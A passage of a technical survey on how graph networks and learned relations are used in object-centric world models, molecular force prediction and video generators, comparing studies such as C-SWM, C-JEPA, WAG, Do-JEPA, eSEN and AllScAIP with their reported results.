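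One task is to predict how many likes, replies and reposts users of the social network Bluesky will receive. The best graph network using edges that record who quoted whom achieved a rank correlation of 0.36 between predicted and actual replies, compared with 0.18 for the best model without edges. For likes, the figures were 0.38 and 0.31. Part of this gain may reflect popularity, since the edges also show how many people quoted a user, while the other features came only from the users' posts.

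A model needs the graph to find the size of a maximum independent set, the largest group of nodes with no edges between them. The nodes in this task have no features. On one family of large graphs, the average error was 0.015 for the best graph network and about 1.4 for the models without edges. A more basic graph network had an error of 2.1, so having the right graph did not guarantee a low error.

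GraphBench supplies these graphs. *AutoGrable* (Cucumides and Geerts, 2026) studies tables, where someone first has to decide what the graph should be. Its method makes each row a node, selects some of the columns, and makes each value in those columns a node connected to the rows that contain it. Two loan applications that list the same employer could then exchange information through the employer's node.

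To choose the columns, AutoGrable groups the rows that match in all of them, predicts each row's label from the labels in its group, and calculates

validation error + λ × (√N₁ + √N₂ + …) ÷ n

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups, n is the number of training rows and λ is a constant. The second term penalises small groups. For 100 rows, the part after λ is 0.1 for a single group, 0.2 for four groups of 25, and 1 if every row is alone. The search adds or removes one column at a time and does not need to train a graph network until it has finished. For the results below, rows matched if their values were equally common in the table, even if the values themselves differed. The scores are AUROC for predicting the labels, with the same type of graph network throughout.

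| Task | No edges | All eligible columns | AutoGrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicleloan | 0.647 | 0.619 | 0.662 |
| twitterbot | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.908 |
| driver-top3 | 0.674 | 0.746 | 0.803 |
| driver-dnf | 0.596 | 0.687 | 0.761 |
| study-outcome | 0.677 | 0.621 | 0.677 |

The gains are largest on the two tasks about racing drivers, where the relevant facts are spread over several linked tables. Using the database's existing links as the graph also helped on these tasks, scoring 0.777 and 0.733. On study-outcome, AutoGrable selected no columns, and every other method that built a graph did worse than using no edges. Cucumides and Geerts kept the type of network fixed, so these results compare ways of building a graph and don't show how graph networks compare with the best other methods for tables.

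## World models that learn objects and their relations together

A world model that learns from video has to find the objects, determine which ones affect one another, and predict what happens next. Each step depends on the one before it. A model that classifies papers or loan applications doesn't need the first step, because it starts with a list of them.

### From video to a plan

Several recent studies use Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block across a flat surface until it matches a target outline. A world model built on slots can handle this in five steps:

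1. **Find the objects.** An encoder turns each video frame into slots, ideally one each for the pusher, the block, the target and the background.
2. **Choose the edges.** The model determines which slots exchange information.
3. **Predict the next slots** from the current ones and an action.
4. **Repeat** to produce a rollout of several steps.
5. **Plan.** A planner tries many sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final slots are closest to the slots of a goal image.

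| Where the error occurs | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | The pusher and the block share a slot | No edge can represent the push |
| Tracking objects | The pusher and the block swap slots | Both seem to jump, and the planner may compare the pusher with the goal's block |
| Choosing edges | The pusher has no edge to the block | The model predicts that the block stays still |
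| Predicting slots | The block's predicted position drifts | Later steps start from the wrong position and may use the wrong edges |
| Planning | The model is too optimistic about one sequence | The planner is especially likely to pick that sequence |

A planner can repair some of these errors later. It can undo a swap by pairing predicted slots with goal slots to minimize the total distance between them, but it can't separate two objects that the encoder has merged.

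### The Contrastive Structured World Model

Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019), in *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, trained the encoder and the graph network together. Their model, C-SWM, uses a convolutional network to produce one mask per object, and a shared network turns each mask into a short vector zᵏ. A graph network then computes how each vector changes:

Δzʲ = f_node( zʲ, aʲ, Σᵢ f_edge(zⁱ, zʲ) )

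Here aʲ is the action applied to object j, and the sum covers all the other slots, so the graph is complete.

C-SWM does not reconstruct images, because a model trained to do so can ignore a small but important object, such as a bullet in a video game. Instead, training minimises

D(zₜ + Δz, zₜ₊₁) + max(0, 1 − D(z̃, zₜ₊₁))

where D is the squared distance between two sets of slots, averaged over the slots, and z̃ is the encoding of a randomly chosen state. The first term rewards accurate predictions. On its own, it would be zero for an encoder that gave every image the same vector. The second term prevents this by penalising different states whose encodings are too close.

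Suppose there is one slot, the true next state is (1, 0) and the prediction is (0.9, 0). The first term is their squared distance, 0.01. If the random state is (1, 0.5), its squared distance from the true next state is 0.25, so the second term is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the total is 0.76. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would have a total of 0 + 1 = 1.

The main tests used five blocks on a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Each action moves one block by one cell, unless another block or the edge of the grid is in the way. The score is the percentage of cases in which, among many encoded test states, the true outcome is closest to the prediction. These are the results for flat shapes:

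| Model | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| C-SWM | 100 | 99.9 |
| No messages between slots | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| One vector for the whole scene | 54.5 | 24.1 |
| Trained to reconstruct pixels | 49.9 | 1.4 |
| Autoencoder without objects | 98.7 | 6.5 |

Removing the messages made almost no difference to predictions one step ahead, although a model without them cannot know that another block is in the way. This is probably because the blocks have about 6.4 million possible arrangements, so the test states rarely include one that differs from the correct state by a single wrong move. Over ten steps, errors accumulate and removing the messages makes a noticeable difference. Separate object vectors mattered much more than messages. C-SWM also had some help finding the objects, because each action came with a label for the block it moved.

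The results were less clear outside the grid worlds. With three bodies under gravity, C-SWM scored 75.5% after ten steps, compared with 67.9% for the autoencoder. On the Atari game Space Invaders, five slots scored best, at 11.8%. On Pong, a single slot (11.5%) beat three (9.5%) and five (5.3%), so dividing the scene into objects did not help there.

### New colours, shapes and combinations

The grid tests contained new arrangements of familiar blocks. In *Generalization properties of contrastive world models*, Ramakrishnan, Cotton and colleagues (2024) tested C-SWM on blocks with new colours or shapes, and on new combinations of familiar colours and shapes. Its predictions were worse in every case, and the drop grew with more changed blocks and more steps. With one changed block and one step, the score was close to normal.

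Ramakrishnan and colleagues looked at the masks to locate the failure. With familiar blocks, each mask covered one object, but with new ones a mask often mixed several. The graph network then moved several objects when the action should have moved only one. It may have learned the correct rule for moving a block but applied it to the wrong things. They inspected the masks by eye and tested only simple synthetic scenes, so they did not measure how much of the error came from the encoder.

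An earlier model generalised to new numbers of objects, but it received the objects from a separate detector. This fits the results from simulators that were given the graph, where shared functions worked well on larger systems once someone had identified the parts.

### Causal-JEPA: hiding whole objects

Even with perfect slots, a model may learn little about interactions. A ball usually keeps rolling in the same direction, so its own past predicts most of its future. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to remove this shortcut by hiding objects during training. Their model, C-JEPA, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), so it predicts the vectors an encoder would produce instead of pixels. Its slots come from a frozen encoder, usually VideoSAUR.

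Suppose a red ball hits a blue one in the third of six frames. C-JEPA might replace the blue ball's slot with a placeholder from the second frame on. The first frame stays visible to identify the missing object. A transformer is trained to fill in the blue ball's slots and predict every slot in the future frames, minimising the squared error of both. The change in the red ball's direction is then the best evidence of what happened to the blue one. After training, the model receives the whole history.

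Nam and colleagues define an object's "influence neighbourhood" as the smallest set of visible variables that contains all the available information about its hidden state. They prove that a model must use this set to reach the lowest possible error on hidden objects, which follows almost directly from the definition. They acknowledge that the set can include objects that aren't causes, such as those that the hidden object affects or that share a cause with it. The proof also covers only filling in hidden slots, so once the blue ball's history is visible again, the model may go back to relying on that history.

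C-JEPA was tested on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Some questions are counterfactual, such as what would have happened without a particular object. The world model extends each video from 128 to 160 frames, and a separate transformer learns to answer questions from the resulting slots. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with two encoders, VideoSAUR and the older SAVi.

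| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR, all questions | VideoSAUR, counterfactual | SAVi, all questions | SAVi, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 77.3 | 41.1 |
| 1 | 84.0 | 49.7 | 78.4 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 84.6 | 50.3 | 83.9 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 79.0 | 43.8 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 73.3 | 34.1 |

The gains are large, but the best number of objects to hide depends on the encoder, and hiding four made the SAVi version much worse. With SAVi slots, C-JEPA also did slightly better than OCVP-Seq, which scored 83.1% on all questions and 56.1% on counterfactual ones. OCVP-Seq is an earlier model that uses separate attention for each object's own motion and for interactions between objects.

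C-JEPA's world model only continues the original video and never simulates a scene with an object removed, so the question-answering network has to infer what would happen without the object. The results are therefore not evidence that C-JEPA learned to simulate counterfactuals.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether hiding whole objects is what helps. Nam and colleagues also hid individual slots at random, or contiguous blocks of slots and frames ("tubes"), while keeping the total amount hidden the same. These are the scores with VideoSAUR when four-sevenths of the slots were hidden:

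| What training hides | All questions | Counterfactual | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 89.4 | 68.8 | 86.9 |
| Random slots | 89.3 | 68.9 | 82.2 |
| Tubes | 89.5 | 69.8 | 82.9 |

Whole-object masking was better only on predictive questions, which ask what happens after the video ends. When only one-seventh was hidden, it scored 49.7% on counterfactual questions, the lowest of the three, against 56.9% and 57.8% for the others. If the gain came from making the model use information from other objects, random masking should have helped less, since it often leaves the same object visible in a neighbouring frame. Much of the benefit on CLEVRER therefore seems to come from masking in general.

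### World-As-Graph: edges from similarity

C-JEPA's transformer lets every slot attend to every other. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *World-As-Graph*, add an explicit graph. Their model, WAG, also uses frozen slots and works as follows:

1. **Build the graph.** Connect each slot to the K slots with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. **Hide some objects.** The usual choice is the slots that appear most often among the neighbours of others.
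3. **Pass messages** along the edges.
4. **Update a memory for each object.** A small recurrent network combines the messages with what the memory already holds.
5. **Predict the future.** Build a new graph from the memories, update them, turn them into predicted slots, and repeat.

Nothing in the first step is learned. The graph changes over time only because the slots do.

On CLEVRER, WAG answered more questions correctly than C-JEPA, scoring 91.4% to 89.4% with VideoSAUR slots and 92.7% to 83.9% with SAVi slots. On counterfactual questions, it scored 73.8% to C-JEPA's 68.8% with VideoSAUR and 75.5% to 60.2% with SAVi. In training, WAG took 143 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 341 for C-JEPA, and used about a sixteenth of the peak memory.

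The fixed rule is risky during long predictions because a small error in a memory can change which slots are most similar. Yang and colleagues show that the neighbours stay the same if every memory's error is below rγ/8, where r is the length of the shortest memory vector and γ is the smallest gap in similarity between a slot's last accepted neighbour and the first rejected one. For example, with vectors of length 1 and a gap of 0.08, the neighbours stay the same if every error is below 0.01.

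As long as the neighbours stay the same, the error e follows

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L eₜ + δ

where δ is the largest new error per step and L measures how strongly the update can magnify an old one. If δ is 0.001 and the rollout starts without error, the bound after ten steps is about 0.0045 for L = 0.8, which is safe. For L = 1.2 it passes 0.01 during the seventh step, and from then on the model may be sending messages along different edges. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and training does not enforce them.

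### Do the edges capture interaction?

Cosine similarity is a strange criterion for choosing edges, because similarity between two slots gives no reason by itself to expect that their objects affect each other. Suppose a slot contains two numbers for appearance and one for position. A red ball at (1, 0, 0) is touching a blue cube at (0, 1, 0), and a second red ball is far away at (1, 0, 0.5). The similarity between the two balls is 0.89, while that between the first ball and the cube is 0. With K = 1, the first ball gets an edge to the second ball and not to the cube it touches. Real slots are more complicated, and training can adapt the rest of the model to this rule.

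The ablations on CLEVRER show how much the edges contribute:

| Version, with VideoSAUR slots | All questions | Counterfactual | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full WAG | 91.37 | 73.76 | 89.54 |
| Random edges | 90.88 | 72.68 | 88.73 |
| Graph kept, but no message passing | 90.97 | 73.42 | 90.33 |
| Memory only, without any graph | 90.63 | 72.68 | 89.15 |
| No memory-based predictor | 90.21 | 71.50 | 85.55 |
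| C-JEPA | 89.40 | 68.81 | 86.93 |

WAG scores 1.97 percentage points higher than C-JEPA overall. The lead is 1.23 points without any graph and 1.48 with random edges, so choosing edges by similarity adds about half a point over choosing them at random. Removing message passing improved the answers to predictive questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the similarity graph captures informative relations, but with only one score for each version, the half-point difference could be due to chance.

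Random edges are an imperfect control because each slot receives edges from three of only six possible neighbours, so a random graph includes half of the similarity edges on average. Even so, the results give little reason to read WAG's graph as an interaction graph. A better test would compare its edges with the collisions in the videos. Yang and colleagues show one video in which the graph changes around a collision, but the slots of the colliding objects also change then, so a similarity graph could change even if it doesn't represent the collision.

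The number of edges matters more on Push-T. Increasing K from 2 to 4 lowered the success rate from 90.7% to 76.7%. The model has six nodes in this task, so giving each one four neighbours makes the graph almost complete. This is good evidence that extra messages can hurt performance, but not that the edges used when K is 2 are the right ones.

### Planning with objects or without them

Push-T also allows a comparison with DINO-WM, which does not represent objects and instead predicts the vectors of 196 image patches. The object-based models use six vectors, four for slots and two for the action and the pusher's own state. C-JEPA's planner samples 300 sequences of 25 actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, and samples new sequences around those. It does this 30 times.

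| World model | Input per frame | Successful episodes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 196 patches of 384 numbers | 91.3 |
| DINO-WM's predictor with slots | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.7 |
| C-JEPA without hidden objects | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.0 |
| C-JEPA | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.7 |
| WAG | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 90.7 |

Replacing patches with slots initially lowered performance by 30 percentage points, but better training recovered nearly all of the loss. The top three models are too close to rank. Over 150 episodes per model, DINO-WM leads WAG by one episode, and WAG leads C-JEPA by three. The practical advantage of slots is speed, since C-JEPA planned 50 episodes in 673 seconds and DINO-WM took 5,763.

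Success rates depended heavily on how training hid the slots. With a quarter of the slots hidden, Nam and colleagues report success rates of 88.7% for hiding whole objects, 84.7% for random slots and 55.3% for tubes. With half hidden, random slots did slightly better than whole objects (84.0% against 82.7%), while tubes fell to 5.3%.

Reinforcement learning instead uses a world model to train a policy that chooses actions. In *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025) first train a world model, FIOC-WM, on recorded experience to model objects, their interactions and rewards. The agent then learns two policies while acting, a high-level one and a low-level one that carries out interactions. FIOC-WM predicted images better than the alternatives in most environments, particularly those with many interactions. DINO-WM did better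 in some others, but by no more than 0.05 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

Nam and colleagues describe two other object-based agents that encourage interaction in different ways. SOLD, a model for robotic manipulation, separates changes over time from interactions between objects. A 2026 agent by Nishimoto and Matsubara relies on methods specific to reinforcement learning.

### Influence that depends on the situation

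Any two billiard balls on a table can collide, so a fixed graph of possible influences connects every pair. At any given moment, though, most of the balls do not affect one another. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) try to learn a separate graph for each moment, containing only the influences active at that moment.

SPARTAN argues that ordinary attention weights are an unreliable guide to which objects affect each other. When predicting a ball's motion, a transformer might give a weight of only 0.05 to the one ball that affects it and amplify that message later, while spreading the remaining weight over balls that have no effect. Keeping only the largest weights would then remove the one true edge. SPARTAN instead samples a 0 or 1 for every possible edge, with a probability that depends on the current states of the two objects, and a 0 blocks the message completely.

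As in repeated message passing, several layers can still carry information between two objects through a third. SPARTAN counts such routes with the matrix

Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

where Aˡ contains the sampled edges of layer l and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for each object keeping its own information. An entry of Ā is the number of routes from one object to another, and an entry of 0 means there is no influence.

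Training then minimizes the number of routes while keeping predictions accurate. A fixed penalty on routes is hard to set because too large a penalty removes every edge. Lei and colleagues therefore first measure the error of a fully connected model and use it as a target. Training concentrates on accuracy while SPARTAN's error is above the target and removes edges once the error falls below it.

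SPARTAN also learns from several versions of an environment, for example with different friction. It receives a label for each version but must infer which objects the change affects. To adapt to an unfamiliar version, it adjusts only one vector that describes the change. Lei and colleagues report that SPARTAN learns more accurate edges than earlier methods, adapts faster from a few examples, and predicts better when they remove objects that should not matter. Removing these objects tests whether a model has learned irrelevant influences, because its predictions would then change.

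### Do these models predict mostly from each object's own past?

The evidence so far is mixed. C-SWM needed message passing only for long predictions. Hiding objects helped C-JEPA, but hiding random slots helped about as much on CLEVRER. WAG lost less than half a point without message passing. On PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles, Nam and colleagues show examples in which C-JEPA's attention focuses more sharply on the object involved in an interaction, but there are no true graphs to compare the attention with.

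In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) propose a more direct test. They save the complete state of a simulator and run it twice from that state, once with an action and once with a reference action, such as doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two runs is an effect of the action. A model that predicted the block's motion only from the block's past would predict the same motion in both runs.

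The Do-JEPA paper re-implemented C-JEPA's masking on the same kind of frozen Push-T slots. The re-implementation's predicted effects were no better than chance at separating what responds to an action from what doesn't. Do-JEPA, which trains on the difference between the two runs, had an AUROC 0.21 higher on this test and an error 30% lower in ordinary prediction.

This is the strongest evidence for the objection, but it is difficult to reconcile with C-JEPA's success at planning, since a planner could hardly choose good pushes with a model that captured nothing about their effects. The re-implementation may have been weaker than the original, or the test may not measure everything the original learned. Do-JEPA also learned from the second run of each pair, which masking does not use.

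In a simulated ring of four objects, where the true graph is known, Resani and Shi found that accurate prediction was little evidence that a model had learned the structure. The model with the lowest prediction error did not represent which object an action hits. Another model had to send the action to exactly one slot, and in every test case it sent it to an irrelevant one. Sparsity determined how many slots received the action, but not which ones. SPARTAN's accuracy target might have ruled out this solution, because the restricted model's prediction error was almost three times that of a model without the restriction.

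Do-JEPA found the right object in 99.95% of cases by using the slot that responded first in training as a label. It learned the edges from the order of the responses, treating a pair as a candidate edge if object B started to change one step after object A. This raised the AUROC for edges from 0.62 to 0.98. In a second simulation, the method failed when the effect passed through several objects between two frames. The F1 score for direct edges fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while the prediction error hardly changed.

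In CausalWorld, a simulation in which a robot finger pushes a block, training on pairs of runs reduced errors about the effects of actions by roughly 20% when the physics changed. But ordinary prediction errors were more than 50% higher than for a control trained on the same data. Adding the new objective to an already trained model avoided most of this increase, though the gain was also smaller. The method also needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state, so it can't be applied directly to recordings of the real world.

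### How realistic the environments are

Almost all of these results come from small, clean simulations. CLEVRER shows at most six simple solids at once. Push-T always has the same three objects on a flat surface, and only one of them pushes anything. SPARTAN's tests include a traffic dataset, and FIOC-WM's include simulated robot manipulation, but none of the studies tests a robot in an ordinary room.

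The CLEVRER and Push-T results also provide little evidence about how well the models handle new combinations of objects. Nam et al. and Yang et al. tested on new videos and starting positions but did not hold out particular numbers or combinations of objects. Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that good predictions for familiar combinations do not guarantee good predictions for new ones.

Extracting object slots, the first step of the pipeline, would be much harder on real video. C-JEPA and WAG both rely on VideoSAUR slots for Push-T, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder limits what their model can achieve. In tests by Sabri and colleagues, VideoSAUR's masks fitted the objects in natural videos poorly. Even before choosing any edges, a predictor trained on such slots would often be modelling parts of objects, or several objects at once.

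## Large models without an explicit graph

On Push-T, DINO-WM planned as well as the object-based models, although it predicted only image patches. World models may therefore not need a graph, either supplied or learned. On this view, a general network with enough data and computation learns the relations it needs, and built-in structure eventually limits it.

The best-known statement of the view is Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) summarises its argument that models with built-in assumptions, such as symmetry, often lose in the long run because larger models can learn the same structure from data. Built-in structure can also be wrong. If a distance cutoff rules out direct forces between distant objects, the model cannot learn such a force, however much data it has.

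Defenders of structure reply that it lets a model learn from less data and helps it with new combinations, such as predicting eight balls in a ring after training on only a few balls. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect a benefit even when data are plentiful. Training gradually narrows down the functions a network might compute, and a network with the right structure starts with far fewer candidates.

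Experiments can test these views by measuring how error falls as computation grows. It often follows a power law,

error = F ÷ C^γ

where C is the computation used in training, and F and γ are constants for each architecture. If structure only lowers F, the structured model keeps the same proportional lead at every budget. If structure raises γ, the lead grows. If it lowers γ, the general network eventually overtakes.

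### Molecules as lists of atoms

Simulating a molecule requires knowing its energy and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations provide both but are slow, so researchers train networks to predict the results. Most of these networks use a graph that connects atoms within a fixed distance of each other, often 6 to 12 Å (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre).

In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer on molecules without giving it a graph. The model received the element and coordinates of every atom, along with the molecule's charge and spin, and every atom could attend to every other. They compared it with eSEN, a graph network that also has rotational symmetry built in. Both models trained on the same four million examples with about the same amount of computation, and the test molecules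 had compositions absent from the training data.

| | eSEN | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Energy error (meV) | 130 | 118 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.0 | 18.4 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (ms) | 26.3 | 17.2 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower, but its force error was 41% higher. Forces matter more in practice, since most simulations rely mainly or entirely on them, as Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. The transformer was faster despite its size because current hardware suits its operations and because eSEN reuses its parameters across many nodes and edges.

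Kreiman and colleagues also simulated ten molecules with each model. The transformer's error in the distribution of distances between atoms was 0.040, against 0.065 for the better of two eSEN versions. This is encouraging, but ten molecules is a small sample, and the reference was a simulation by a larger learned model.

The transformer improved predictably with size. Kreiman and colleagues accurately predicted the error of a model with 306 million parameters from models with 5 to 90 million, and in pretraining the gains continued up to a billion. These results cover only the transformer, so they do not show whether its force error would ever fall below that of a graph network given the same extra computation.

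This transformer still has some relational structure. It receives the atoms as separate entities, applies the same functions to all of them, and in its final form ignores their order. Kreiman and colleagues removed the choice of edges and the built-in geometry. Their result is evidence that a model can do without supplied edges, but it doesn't show whether a model can also do without supplied nodes.

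### What attention learned about distance

Kreiman and colleagues averaged the transformer's attention weights over many pairs of atoms to find out what it had learned about distance. In the early layers, the weight fell roughly as 1/r², where r is the distance between the atoms, like the electrostatic force between two charges. In later layers, it fell roughly as 1/r, like electrostatic energy. Attention dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å, the range in which designers of graph networks usually set their cutoff.

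The transformer also adapted its range to an atom's surroundings, which a fixed cutoff cannot do. Kreiman and colleagues measured the radius that contained 90% of each atom's attention and found that, in later layers, it was larger for more isolated atoms. These results are averages, and individual attention heads varied considerably. One focused almost entirely on the nearest atom, and another gave distant atoms more weight than close ones.

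Attention weights can be misleading about influence, the objection that motivated SPARTAN. Kreiman and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, replacing the real energies with artificial ones. Every pair of atoms contributed 1/r^α to the total, with α set to 1, 2 or 4, and the transformer learned to predict only the total. Attention fell more steeply with distance when α was larger. With more data and larger models, the exponent of the attention weights came close to the true one but remained slightly too low.

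This is good evidence that the attention pattern reflects the physical law and not just a general preference for nearby atoms. But the experiment changed the training data, not the trained network. A more direct test would block attention between two atoms and check whether the predicted forces changed as if the atoms no longer interacted. Kreiman and colleagues report no such test. The attention weights therefore show that the transformer has learned the right dependence on distance, but not that it uses this dependence to predict forces in the way a physicist would expect.

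### Does built-in symmetry still help at scale?

Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces on its atoms by the same amount. An equivariant network such as eSEN guarantees this by design. Other networks have to learn it, often from randomly rotated copies of the training examples.

Bigi and colleagues estimate how many rotated or reordered copies of a structure a network would need in training if it had to distinguish changes as small as 0.1 Å. For atoms up to 4 Å away, about 20,000 orientations are enough, which is realistic for a large dataset. Learning to ignore the order of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, or about 2.7 × 10³². Almost all current models are therefore built to ignore atom order, while several learn how to handle rotation from data.

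However, the figure for order is a worst case. When Kreiman and colleagues numbered the atoms so that their transformer could detect the order, shuffling them changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, under 5% of the model's usual error. The transformer had largely learned to ignore order after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Kreiman and colleagues still don't recommend leaving out permutation symmetry, because it is easy to build in.

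A network that can learn a symmetry from data may still do better with the symmetry built in. Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated collisions between three to ten rigid objects. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The exponents γ were 0.24 for the equivariant model and 0.27 for the ordinary one, a difference within the margin of error, so the ratio between their errors stayed roughly constant. With little data the gap was much larger, but training the ordinary transformer for thousands of passes on transformed copies of the data closed it.

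Both transformers were given information about which surfaces belonged to the same object. Half of their attention heads could connect only surfaces of the same object, and both models had to move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved the results in preliminary tests. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of symmetry well, but it provides little evidence about networks that have to learn which surfaces belong together.

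Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of building in rotational symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of graph network on up to 34 million molecules. Error fell in proportion to C^−γ, where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry, 0.17 and 0.26 for two intermediate designs, and 0.40 for eSEN. At these rates, ten times as much computation reduces the error by 28% for the network without rotational symmetry and by 60% for eSEN. They conclude that designers should not leave fundamental symmetries for a model to learn.

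But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. The unconstrained one got worse as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made it deeper, so message-passing problems such as over-squashing may explain part of its low exponent. A comparison within eSEN is more convincing, because more detailed geometric features raised the exponent there too. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training them was unstable.

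*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) tests both a transformer and an equivariant graph network. With 100,000 training examples, making the model ten times larger reduced the error by about 59% for the graph network and 24% for the transformer. But this is a small dataset, and both sides of the dispute expect structure to help when data are scarce.

In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) found that some built-in geometry stopped helping with much more data. Each layer of their model, AllScAIP, applies attention among neighbouring atoms, then among all atoms. Two optional encodings supply angles and distances. The table gives errors for a model with 85 million parameters, in meV per atom for energy and meV/Å for force.

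| Version | Energy, 4 million examples | Force, 4 million | Energy, 102 million examples | Force, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and global attention | 1.16 | 6.88 | 0.67 | 5.10 |
| Global attention only | 1.25 | 7.55 | 0.64 | 5.23 |
| Neither | 1.72 | 8.48 | 0.96 | 6.15 |

With 4 million examples, removing the encodings raised the force error by 10%. With 102 million, it raised the force error by only 3%, slightly lowered the energy error, and made the model 3.6 times faster. But in a model with 35 million parameters, removing the encodings raised the force error by 9% on both datasets, so more data alone did not reduce the need for them.

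Global attention became more valuable with more data. Removing it from the version without encodings increased the energy error by 38% with the smaller dataset and by 50% with the larger one. This supports Sutton's view that a hand-built restriction, in this case to nearby atoms, can eventually hold a model back. But Qu and colleagues kept the local neighbour graph in every version, so their experiment doesn't show that the model could work without the graph.

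Bigi and colleagues likewise report that models without built-in rotational symmetry can be faster and more accurate than models that have it when trained on large datasets, though they often need more passes through the data. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) extends this approach to properties other than energy, and reports that its model matches or improves on released reference models and takes less compute to run. Both papers use a graph network called PET, so their results are evidence against requiring built-in symmetry, but not against using graphs.

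The conflict with Ngo and Ravanbakhsh may arise because their unconstrained model passed simple messages between neighbours, whereas PET and AllScAIP use attention. The evidence does not support a general rule that structure matters more or less as models grow.

### Testing video models on physical rules

Molecular models receive the exact position of every atom, but a video model receives pixels and has to learn about objects, relations and physics together. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's video generator Sora started a debate about whether such systems are real world models.

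A realistic video is weak evidence about whether the model that generated it has learned physical dynamics. If a generated apple falls, the model may have computed the effect of gravity or only followed a text prompt that mentioned the fall, an ambiguity that *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) describes. It may also have reproduced a similar video from its training data. A useful test is one where these explanations predict different results.

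In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) controlled all of the training data. They trained standard video generators on simulated videos of simple shapes that move and collide according to classical mechanics. They then tested the models on familiar conditions, new combinations of familiar objects, and conditions outside the training range. For the tests of new combinations, they varied the number of combinations in the training videos.

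Kang and colleagues found that video models generalised perfectly under familiar conditions. Predictions for new combinations improved measurably with scale, but the models failed outside the training range. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for video models to discover fundamental physical laws.

Kang and colleagues also tested their models on unfamiliar cases and found that the models imitated the most similar training example. Colour counted most towards similarity, followed by size, velocity and shape. Suppose the training videos show slow red balls and fast blue ones, and the test begins with a fast red ball. A model that has learned inertia will keep the ball moving fast, but one that matches examples mainly by colour would tend to slow it down.

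This result also affects how to interpret scores on new combinations. With enough combinations in training, a new one will usually closely resemble one the model has seen, so the model can do well by imitation. Better scores on new combinations could therefore come from either rule learning or recall, but the failures outside the training range are evidence against rule learning.

Nobody can control the training data of large commercial models in this way. *The Flip Test* (2026) instead uses pairs of nearly identical images that must lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a ball might rest just to the left of a ridge in one image and just to the right in the other. A similar video remembered from training does not help, because it would match both images about equally well. A model that guessed independently between two outcomes would get both right in a quarter of pairs, while one that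 always predicted the same outcome would never get both right.

Of 11 current video models, only the best two scored above chance, and none did so on simulated pairs. CogVideoX1.5-5B-I2V scored 9.3%. Larger models, newer versions and specialised training helped very little. Scores below chance suggest that the models often continue both images in the same way, despite the small difference that determines the outcome.

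*Apple-π* (2026) tests combinations of physical laws. Video models generally did worse when a scene involved several laws in succession than when it involved only gravity, momentum or inertia. The paper attributes this to difficulty carrying the result of one event, such as a ball's speed after a fall, into the next. This is plausible, but scores could fall even without that difficulty, because a model that handled each of two events correctly 70% of the time, independently, would get both right only 49% of the time. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws, which suggests that they have trouble recognising and tracking objects.

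Video models have particular trouble with interactions between objects. *Physion-Eval* (2026) reports good results for flames and sunsets, but a sharp drop in realism when objects affect one another. In the generated videos, an object crushed by a hydraulic press partly regained its shape, and dropped plates stayed intact. *VGI-Bench* (2026) gives an example in which a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid does not roll down. Models also lost track of objects' identities and positions, and sometimes broke physical laws to reach an assigned goal.

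One would expect these kinds of errors from a model without reliable entities and relations, but they don't show that an explicit graph would fix them. The main tests of C-JEPA and WAG used far simpler scenes than these benchmarks. A fair comparison would test both kinds of model on the same realistic videos.

### Where a graph still has an advantage

Graph networks still have a measured advantage in predicting molecular forces. A larger version of eSEN beat the plain transformer, and after training on 102 million examples it had a force error of 4.76 meV/Å, compared with 5.24 for AllScAIP. Supplied edges also helped the agents that glued towers together, especially with ten-block towers, which they had not seen in training.

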